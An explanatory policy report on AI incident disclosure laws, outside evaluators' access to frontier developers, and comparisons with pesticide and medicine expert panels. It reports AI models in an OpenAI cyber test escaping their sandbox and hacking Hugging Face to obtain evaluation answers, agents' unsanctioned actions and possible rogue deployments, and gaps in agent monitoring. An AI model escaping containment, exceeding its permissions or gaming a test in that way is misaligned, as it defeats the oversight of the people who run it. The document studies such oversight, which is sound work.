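The first big test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could attack software. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. Arnold and Llerena recount that the models exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models and datasets, to obtain the answers to the evaluation.

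*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew the attacker was OpenAI's software. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later.

In the EU, OpenAI also informed the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026). Herbosch and Bastians argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so it would be harder to apply to a similar escape involving only an unreleased model. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test. The Code covers more than the Act, but only for companies that have signed it.

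Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from "a corporate blog post", according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. This is compatible with Herbosch's account if OpenAI notified the AI Office after publishing, or if Benifei did not know about the notification. The order matters because the Code's five-day deadline starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

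**In California**, the law probably did not require the breach to be reported. Three of SB 53's four categories of critical incident require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has three conditions: a model deceives its developer to get around controls, it does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the first two were arguably met, since the models bypassed their restrictions in a test that was not meant to include a real attack. They doubt the third, because the damage was limited and nobody was hurt. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state agreed the breach fell below the threshold.

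Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly that officials often cannot judge whether a model was deceptive, or how much risk it revealed, until they have the details a report would contain. Under SB 53, the developer makes that judgement first and reports only if it decides the incident qualifies.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What an international assessor could cite |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by an autonomous AI agent | The attack, but not whose models carried it out |
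| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its account | OpenAI's summary |
| Date not public | OpenAI notifies the AI Office | Nothing from the file |
| By 9 September | California says SB 53 did not require a report | The state's position |
| By 2 October | California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena | The existence of the subpoena |
| 14 October | Euronews reports that the AI Office has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | The general subjects of the questions |
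| 16 November | The attorney general sues OpenAI | The state's allegations |

An assessor could not connect the breach to OpenAI until 21 July, when the company disclosed it in a post that no disclosure law is known to have required. If OpenAI had told only the AI Office, the notification would have stayed confidential, and California would have had no report to count in its yearly totals. The public record would have shown only an attack by an unidentified agent, which an assessor might reasonably have classified as criminal misuse instead of loss of control.

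### Why regulators cannot pass on the files

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they obtain under it. Article 78(5) makes an exception for information shared with regulators in other countries under a confidentiality agreement. Arnold and Llerena hope the United States will use this exception.

The exception does not apply to either international assessment, because the UN panel is not a regulator or a national body, and independent experts write the Safety Report. The EU has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but that nominee could not share confidential files with the panel. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts, which supports the AI Office, is also bound by confidentiality.

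SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from California's public records law. The state may send incident reports to its governor, its legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but the law does not mention foreign or international bodies. Information about internal use can be even harder to share, because some state laws restrict officials from passing it on. Arnold and Llerena criticise these restrictions because the information could matter to national security and is of little use "locked away in a state agency in Illinois".

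In China, the 2023 rules on generative AI require officials who carry out assessments to keep state and commercial secrets confidential. The Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. That ban does not cover a scientific panel, but a cautious company would probably ask for permission anyway.

None of these rules stops a regulator from publishing totals. California must publish anonymised, combined information about incidents every year from 2027. Even a bare count would help assessors, although it would include only incidents above the state's high threshold.

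A common format would make incident counts from different places easier to combine. The EU aims to align its incident monitoring with the OECD's framework where possible, according to the law firm Freshfields. But the Commission's draft guidance on this covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Latham & Watkins, another law firm, notes that the guidance does not address the separate duty on developers of models with systemic risk.

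### What the laws have produced so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies. More than 30 companies received them. Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the second group went especially to companies that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training content. Some developers had apparently not complied with the duty to publish those summaries a year after it began.

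Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer questions about their summer incidents because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Representative Casar's office had asked Anthropic similar questions, but unlike the Commission, it could not fine the company for an incomplete answer.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The request for a count suggests that incident reports had not provided one. A company could have complied fully and still left this gap, because it must report serious incidents but not every escape from a test.

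In September, a Commission spokesman warned that the EU could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Two months later, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell were still urging EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations, removal from the market and fines.

The clearest dispute under California's SB 53 concerned whether OpenAI had followed its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work on its own for long periods, and that the wording had been ambiguous. Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its published framework can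 face a penalty, which makes the document more useful to assessors than a voluntary promise but also gives companies a reason to word it vaguely.

The attorney general used older powers to learn more about OpenAI's incidents. *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that the November lawsuit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition. It describes at least 80 incidents as undisclosed, but Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports the claim as being that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests and publicly disclosed 27 of these cases, or about a third.

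No court has tested these figures, and plaintiffs present the evidence that suits their case. But California filed its complaint less than four months after OpenAI's announcement, while the models were still recent. The lawsuits that opened the tobacco and PFAS files came decades after the companies' first warnings.

### Objections to mandatory disclosure

**Incident reports can contain too little detail to be useful.** The state laws require little more than the date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what this leaves out about the Hugging Face breach, including how secure the sandbox was, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. They recommend giving agencies the power to set detailed requirements and to investigate. California's subpoena shows why investigation matters, since even a well-designed form will omit questions that nobody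 anticipated.

**Developers may avoid looking for danger.** SB 53 requires a summary of "any" assessment of risk from internal use, so a company that does less assessment has less to report. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum standards for the assessments and letting companies report some findings anonymously, so that the most careful company does not look like the most dangerous. However, an assessor could not tell from an anonymous report which developer's models had failed.

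**Mandatory reports may discourage voluntary ones.** The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, makes this argument in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. Its six member companies have had an agreement since March 2025 to share information about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum fears they would share less if doing so could trigger a duty to report. It also argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with minor cases, and that voluntary channels are better for near misses.

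The forum's agreement lets companies learn from one another, but it does not let assessors learn from them. The forum reports "concrete safety and security improvements" without describing any, and it is still exploring how to share information with governments. It is right that a flood of trivial reports would help nobody, but a narrow definition of what to report can exclude important events. California's law did not cover the Hugging Face breach, even though experts had worried about such an event for years. Arnold and Llerena would use a broad definition for short reports and a narrow one for detailed reports.

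**Early reports may be wrong.** The forum warns that short deadlines leave no time to find the cause, and Anthropic's revised account of its incidents supports this. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice followed by a full report, and the EU's Code already works similarly. The later report matters most to assessors, who would need to know that one exists.

Hackers who broke into a regulator could learn how several companies' models fail and use that knowledge in attacks. This is a good reason to limit what regulators collect about unfixed flaws and to protect it well.

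Compliance costs money, and rules differ between places. SB 53 limits most of the cost by applying its heavier duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which already write most of the required documents. Regular reports covering several models could cost less than a separate report for every launch, and METR has argued that they also reduce the temptation to rush.

Differences between jurisdictions are a bigger problem for assessors than for large companies. The same breach could be a serious incident under EU law, fall below California's threshold and, if it happened in China, count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Combined official totals would then depend as much on legal definitions as on the actual danger. A single federal law could fix this within the United States, but one that overrode state laws without adding new reporting duties would leave assessors with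 even less evidence.

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Critics who suspect regulatory capture will see a large company seeking rules that burden its rivals. The request is also at least some evidence that OpenAI thinks it could bear the cost of a stricter law.

Even with stronger reporting duties, regulators would still rely on what developers tell them. The November open letter to EU leaders points out that the most demanding duties in the AI Act depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office now has the legal power to demand access to a model for this purpose. It has a few dozen evaluators and more than 30 companies to supervise, so it will probably need outside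 help.

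## What outside evaluators learn when companies let them in

METR, which already advises the AI Office under a technical assistance contract, could provide part of that help. It has no legal power to inspect anyone, so it relies on *privileged access*, meaning access to models, data or staff that companies give under agreed conditions and that the public does not have. Those conditions affect how much an evaluator can learn and how much of it an international assessor can later cite.

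### The Frontier Risk Report

The fullest example of such access is METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, after which METR published the *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. The report is more than 300 pages long, and Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, describes it as the first independent assessment of loss-of-control risks across the industry. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

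The procedure had five steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models during a window from 16 February to 16 March 2026, including the models' unedited written reasoning.
2. Each company answered a detailed questionnaire, designed by METR, about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
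4. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. Until it had approved any, it could leave the pilot silently and for any reason.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment, but they had no right to approve the text.

METR also ran its own tests. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenge tasks among the evidence, along with incidents that companies had reported to it privately. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment at the time, but could not have made it very hard to stop.

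METR assessed each company as a whole, whether or not it was about to release a model. Regular assessments of this kind would also cover models that stay inside the company and never get a system card. METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

The redaction statement at the front of the report is also useful to assessors. In it, METR says that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to its conclusions at the companies' request. Readers cannot see the missing passages, but METR has read them and has no stake in hiding them. METR acknowledges that it flagged a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and that it cut some interesting supporting details without a note. Companies could also ask METR to anonymise facts, so an assessor may learn that something happened at one of the four companies but not which one.

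The option to leave silently is a bigger weakness. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the published report would have looked the same. As in Dye's problem, readers cannot interpret a company's absence without knowing whether it ever took part. METR offered the option partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. For the same reason, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main findings.

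### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR built its own case about the risk. It had earlier tried the narrower task of checking a developer's case. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued in a pilot report that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low.

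For that review, METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another team at Anthropic, sample data from behavioural tests and the evidence behind one of the company's decisions about a safety threshold. The redacted passages held technical details, such as how Anthropic filtered training data and how its models differed from one generation to the next. METR judged the redactions on four points:

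- how much Anthropic had removed
- whether its public reasons were justified
- whether it had struck a fair balance between its own interests and the public's
- whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report

Only one group of redactions mattered to METR's assessment. It covered estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, Anthropic had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. The argument that Opus 4 had no surprising abilities depended partly on these estimates, which METR could not directly verify. METR agreed that Anthropic could keep them secret but recommended a public summary, and the final report told readers that METR had received an estimate.

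The most valuable discovery came from a question rather than a redacted passage. METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Google later made a similar training error with a Gemini model, which distorted a safety measurement.

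METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, in case the answers misrepresented the facts. It had interviewed one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers, but a single interview with a volunteer would be unlikely to expose a company determined to deceive.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, describes five redactions. Anthropic attributed four to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR thought that one of the four was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of another redacted passage with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions.

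Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions changed METR's assessment in more places. METR dropped or softened several objections because of explanations that never appeared in Anthropic's report. In one answer, Anthropic said that its test of whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious tasks unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the company had reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

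METR did not review whether Anthropic should have published each of these answers. A reviewer's statement about redactions therefore covers text the company wrote and then removed, but not facts it never put in the report. An assessor who reads that the redactions were unimportant could easily assume that the public report contains all the important evidence.

METR reviewed two drafts of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report and published both reviews. Anthropic revised the report after reading the first review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR recommends the first review to readers because it covers the report as METR first received it. METR also published two versions of its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research. In both cases, an appendix explains how the two versions differ, and the Opus 4.6 appendix lists every objection METR dropped.

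### Evaluators inside the companies

In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic looking for weaknesses in the systems that monitor the company's AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the visit found several that Anthropic had not known about, and that the company fixed one of them within 24 hours. In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which it ran with Redwood Research, another safety organisation. METR's *Updates* records that this exercise also found a number of new weaknesses.

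These results support the suspicion that safeguards look stronger from outside than they are. The earlier evidence came only from Anthropic, and now there is a case from a second company. Although a skilled tester with several weeks will find failures in most complicated software, neither company had found these failures itself, and readers could not have found them in its system cards.

METR and Redwood also investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's offices in July and August 2026. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six so the investigators could clear up questions about the data. Charnock and colleagues report that they still could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

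### What government institutes receive

Governments have negotiated access too. In 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share model access and research, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. In August 2024 the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, Google DeepMind agreed to work more closely with the British institute.

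Both institutes can get much more access than ordinary customers. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes "deep system access" to Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards in 2025. Anthropic said that it had supplied internal documents and versions of its systems ranging from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. OpenAI said that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company fixed within one business day. Other researchers lack an unprotected version when they try to repeat a developer's tests of dangerous abilities.

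Few governments have this access. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos for safety testing in April 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the British and American testers chose to tell them.

The British institute sometimes publishes its results without naming the models. In May 2024 it reported on five models it called Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, and found that the safeguards of all five were easy to get around. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 combined results from more than 30 systems. In one comparison of two unnamed models released six months apart, experts needed about 40 times as long to get past the later model's safeguards against biological misuse.

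Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and an assessor can still cite the trend. But outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from one careful company or the whole industry, compare the result with the developer's system card, or repeat the test. Guidance from the UK AI Security Institute calls for evaluation reports that let others replicate the results, which is hard when a model is identified only by a code name such as Purple.

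The institute does name models in other cases. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs in July 2026, involving agents powered by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system afterwards but did not rule out a law requiring tests before release.

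These results can reach the International AI Safety Report once they are public. The UK AI Security Institute has unusually close ties to the Safety Report and has housed its secretariat. In a February 2024 progress report, the institute announced that it had published the Safety Report's founding principles and begun testing models before release. But those principles do not give the Safety Report's writers access to the institute's test files. The writers could not cite an unpublished result that contradicted their draft, even if the person who produced it worked in the same building as a member of the secretariat.

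There are good reasons for this separation. Companies might share less if their confidential results could end up in an international report. The British government would also gain private influence over the text if its testers could contribute evidence that other countries' nominees could not examine. The drawback is that the writers learn from the institute only what any other reader could.

### Proposals for embedded assessment and auditing

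So far companies have mostly let evaluators in for short visits. Charnock and colleagues propose making *embedded assessments* permanent. Independent evaluators would work in a developer's offices and have much the same access to systems, documents and staff as the company's own risk assessors. They would first examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. The company would need a specific reason to refuse a request for information.

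Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that merely embarrassed it, and the evaluators would state whether the cuts affected their conclusions. They would take serious problems first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body and, as the system matured, to a government body.

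Regulators in other industries already work on site. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and the main federal bank regulator keeps examiners at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Working on site can also be safer than remote access, because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave sensitive files where they are. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

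Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. An evaluator working on site may overhear trade secrets, and a court may order a company to hand over what an outside expert wrote, as happened to the bank Capital One after a data breach. A company that volunteers for scrutiny could also end up looking worse than one that refuses. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised access, vetting and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. But they think developers will largely have to accept embarrassment, since uncovering improprieties is part of the purpose of outside evaluation.

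They prefer a guarantee that companies cannot block findings at all, but they also discuss a compromise in which a company could block the findings and not the announcement that an assessment took place. This would still be much better than letting a company withdraw silently. Readers would know that the company had seen the findings and decided against publication, and readers could conclude that the findings were unfavourable, as Grossman's and Milgrom's theory predicts.

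Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and would also judge its practices against regulations, industry standards and its own policies. To tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves, they define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

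| Level | What it provides | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditors and a focus on particular systems | A starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a view of the whole company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
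| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust and wider coverage of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible, needs research and pilots |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible, needs research and pilots |

The assurance levels would help international assessors more than the phrase "independently evaluated", which can describe anything from an afternoon of testing a chatbot to the Frontier Risk Report. That report has some features of AAL-2, since METR examined whole companies and used a good deal of confidential information, but it depended on the companies' answers to a questionnaire. No audit possible today could rule out that a developer had lied about something important.

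Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models and software. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer apply. An assessor citing an audit several months later could then check whether it was still valid. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the Safety Report, is one of the paper's many co-authors, so he is familiar with the idea. Three METR employees are also co-authors, and their organisation might gain work from an audit system.

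Developers and governments have begun to act on some proposals for outside evaluation. Dario Amodei has promised an external team ongoing access at Anthropic, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. OpenAI's Sam Altman has made a similar promise. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for qualified external evaluators, but does not specify what access is appropriate for them.

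### Who controls the text, the access and the money

METR's agreements show how much an evaluator's freedom can vary, even when the organisation stays the same.

| Engagement | Main access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, one staff interview | Review under a nondisclosure agreement, no changes made |
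| Opus 4.6 sabotage review, March 2026 | Unredacted report and private answers | Redaction and a general veto, one objection reworded |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models and questionnaires at four companies | No veto over the report, but control over non-public facts and a silent exit |
| OpenAI incident investigation, July–August 2026 | Six days on site, transcripts and other data | Redaction of any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |

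In March 2026 METR wrote that it wanted to move away from general vetoes. It managed this in May, but Anthropic had a veto again over the review that METR published in October. Anthropic has used these powers with restraint. The one change it obtained in March made an objection reveal less about how it had trained Opus 4.6, and METR did not consider the lost detail important to its main conclusions. But a veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewer knows about it while writing.

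A company's power to end access may matter more. If it dislikes a review, it can decline the next one, and most of these engagements carried no obligation to repeat them. A law like Illinois's removes that option, but the developer still hires the auditor and could look for a lenient one. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, accreditation and a public body to oversee the auditors.

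METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies, though it does use free computing credits from those it examines. Donations provide most of its funding, and it now refuses them from employees of frontier developers. It was previously open to such donations if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. At that time, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that the organisation was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

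METR's donors include the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. These ties don't make its findings less reliable, but when METR, British government testers and a European regulator agree about a model, an assessor should check whether they reached that view independently before counting them as three confirmations.

Donations have been enough so far for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Few other evaluators are likely to find donors on that scale, and annual audits of every large developer would need steadier funding. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, so that none of them chooses and pays its own evaluator. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, which represents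 the companies being evaluated, set up the fund. It would be safer to collect the money as a compulsory fee and let a public body choose the evaluators.

Evaluators also compete with the companies for staff. Barnes complained of the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking a job with a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar waiting periods for AI, but admit that these could make it harder to recruit from an already small pool of experts.

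## How expert panels on pesticides, medicines and ozone handle company data

METR negotiates its access with each company separately, while expert bodies on pesticides, medicines and ozone-depleting gases have for decades used confidential company data under standing rules. The table compares four of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Why companies supply data | Who reads the originals | What the public sees | Who can check |
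|---|---|---|---|---|
| International pesticide panel (JMPR) | They want an international residue limit | The panel's experts | Summaries | Regulators that hold the same studies |
| EU pesticide approval, since 2021 | They cannot sell without approval | EU and national authorities | Most of each study | Anyone |
| EU medicine approval | They cannot sell without approval | EU and national authorities | Clinical reports with redactions | Anyone, but without patients' individual records |
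| Ozone-depleting gases (AFEAS) | They volunteered | An accountant | Totals | Scientists who measure the atmosphere |

### The pesticide panel

The Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) is the closest of these to an international AI panel. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and WHO run it. It has met every year since 1963, and its members serve in a personal capacity, according to the RBM Partnership to End Malaria. WHO's experts review a pesticide's toxicity and estimate how much of it a person can safely eat each day. FAO's experts review how farmers use it and how much stays on the crop, then propose maximum residue levels.

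FAO/WHO's *List of Substances Scheduled for New Compounds, Periodic Reevaluation, Follow Up Evaluation* (2023) sets out the procedure for the 2024 meeting:

1. In October 2023 the secretariat named the pesticides it would review and invited governments, producers, other organisations and individuals to send data.
2. Submitters had until December to send detailed laboratory reports, published or unpublished, including the results for each animal.
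3. The experts met for ten days in September 2024.
4. FAO and WHO then publish summaries of the studies, with the panel's evaluation.
5. The secretariat returns the files at the submitter's expense or destroys them. It can keep key material for up to five years.

The secretariat promises to use confidential studies only for JMPR's evaluation. Other FAO/WHO committees do not get them unless the submitter agrees. WHO's *Food Contaminants*, a June 2026 call for data by the sister panel on food additives, contains the same promise. The experts do not have to rely on the company's own summary. For the 2024 meeting, they evaluated the original studies as well as the company's dossier and the published literature, according to FAO/WHO's *Pesticide residues in food* (2025).

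JMPR has no more legal power over companies than the AI assessments do. FAO's *Data and information required for JMPR evaluations* says that the panel is not a regulator and so cannot, strictly speaking, "require" data. But companies have a good reason to send it, because governments use JMPR's advice to set residue limits in the Codex Alimentarius, a collection of international food standards. An importing country may turn away crops if no limit covers the residue. A pesticide can also lose its existing limits if nobody supplies data for a periodic review.

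Outsiders cannot check the panel's reading of a study, because they can see only the summary and not the report behind it, which the secretariat may have destroyed. Readers therefore have to trust the experts, which makes conflicts of interest more damaging. In May 2016 the Guardian reported that the chair of JMPR's meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate was also a senior officer of the International Life Sciences Institute, which had received about $1 million from Monsanto and a pesticide industry group in 2012. He said the post was unpaid. If the studies had been public, his critics could have challenged the panel's reading of them instead.

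### Two verdicts on glyphosate

IARC, WHO's cancer agency, relies on public evidence, while the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on pesticides, also reads company files. In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic to humans. In November EFSA concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard.

A common explanation, that IARC and EFSA answered different questions, accounts for little of their disagreement. In general, IARC identifies hazards while EFSA assesses risks, as Lincoln Daily News reported in 2015. A *hazard* is something that can cause harm at some dose, and *risk* is the likelihood of harm at the doses people actually encounter. But EFSA has to identify hazards before it can assess risks, and its conclusion on cancer was about the hazard.

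The distinction helps explain JMPR's 2016 conclusion. The panel could not exclude the possibility that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but it judged that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk to people through their diet. This conclusion is compatible with IARC's.

IARC assessed both glyphosate and the commercial products that contain it, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone. This difference mattered most for the evidence on genetic damage, because many published studies tested the products. Manufacturers do not disclose the products' full composition, so researchers cannot easily tell which ingredient caused an effect.

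The difference in evidence between IARC and EFSA was smaller than it sounds. IARC still asks for studies that are openly published or accepted for publication, but it allows exceptions. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, found only one published study of whether pure glyphosate causes cancer in rats, and it showed no significant effect. IARC therefore also relied on two company studies in mice and four in rats, through summaries by JMPR and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EFSA read the original reports and accepted five more studies that IARC did not have.

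The two bodies disagreed even about the studies they shared, so the five extra studies did not cause the split. EFSA (2015) explained that IARC saw significant effects in two of the rat studies and significant trends in two of the mouse studies, while the EU's reviewers did not consider these findings meaningful.

One of the shared mouse studies, from 1983, shows how this could happen. It had four groups of about 50 male mice. Kidney tumours were found in 1 untreated mouse, and in 0, 1 and 3 mice at the low, middle and high doses. A *trend test* checks whether tumours become more common with dose across all the groups. Chance alone would produce a trend this strong about 3% of the time, which is below the usual 5% limit. A *pairwise test* compares one treated group with the untreated one. For the high dose, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 32% of the time. IARC relied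 on the trend. The EU's reviewers gave more weight to pairwise tests and to tumour rates in untreated mice from other experiments. EFSA also considered effects at high doses unreliable, because a dose that makes an animal generally ill may cause tumours indirectly.

The German assessment on which EFSA based its review recorded a significant trend in malignant lymphoma in both of the additional mouse studies that EFSA accepted. EFSA discounted these trends for much the same reasons. IARC and EFSA also reviewed the same studies of farmers and other exposed people, but IARC judged the evidence of cancer "limited" and EFSA judged it "very limited".

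Most of the split therefore came from how the two bodies interpreted evidence. Tarazona and colleagues give more weight to the extra studies, but they worked for EFSA and its German counterpart and were explaining their own assessment. They also compared 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had classified. About half had equivalent classifications, the EU was stricter on 14, and IARC on 11. Reading company studies evidently does not always make assessors more lenient, although 8 of IARC's 11 stricter classifications came from its recent assessments.

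The glyphosate case gives an AI panel a reason to publish detailed summaries even when the underlying files stay closed. IARC could challenge the prevailing view of the company studies only because JMPR and the EPA had published enough about them. It could not do the same for the five studies it had not seen.

### How the EU opened pesticide studies

EFSA refused to release important parts of the glyphosate studies because they could contain commercial secrets. Four members of the European Parliament and another applicant challenged the refusals, and in March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases. EU law presumes an overriding public interest in disclosing information about emissions into the environment. The court reasoned that farmers release glyphosate outdoors, so studies of its harmful effects count as information about emissions. It held that the companies' commercial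 interests therefore could not justify secrecy. This reasoning depends on a substance being released into the environment, so it would be hard to extend to a safety test of an AI model.

Scientists could then examine studies that previously only officials had read. In 2021 Armen Nersesyan and Siegfried Knasmüller of the Medical University of Vienna assessed 53 company studies of genetic damage from glyphosate and judged 34 of them unreliable. A campaign group commissioned their review, so it warrants some of the caution that a company's review would. But anyone who disagrees with it can now consult the same studies.

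Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021, made disclosure routine. EFSA publishes the studies behind an application early in its assessment and asks the public for comments. A company can ask EFSA to withhold certain items, such as details of a manufacturing process, but must show that disclosure could cause significant harm. Publication does not give competitors the right to use the studies in their own applications, which removes one good reason for keeping them secret.

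The regulation also covers studies that a company might prefer not to submit. Before a study for an application begins, the company must notify EFSA of the study's title, purpose, laboratory and planned dates. Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA too. If the company later leaves the study out of its application without a valid reason, EFSA can refuse to consider the application.

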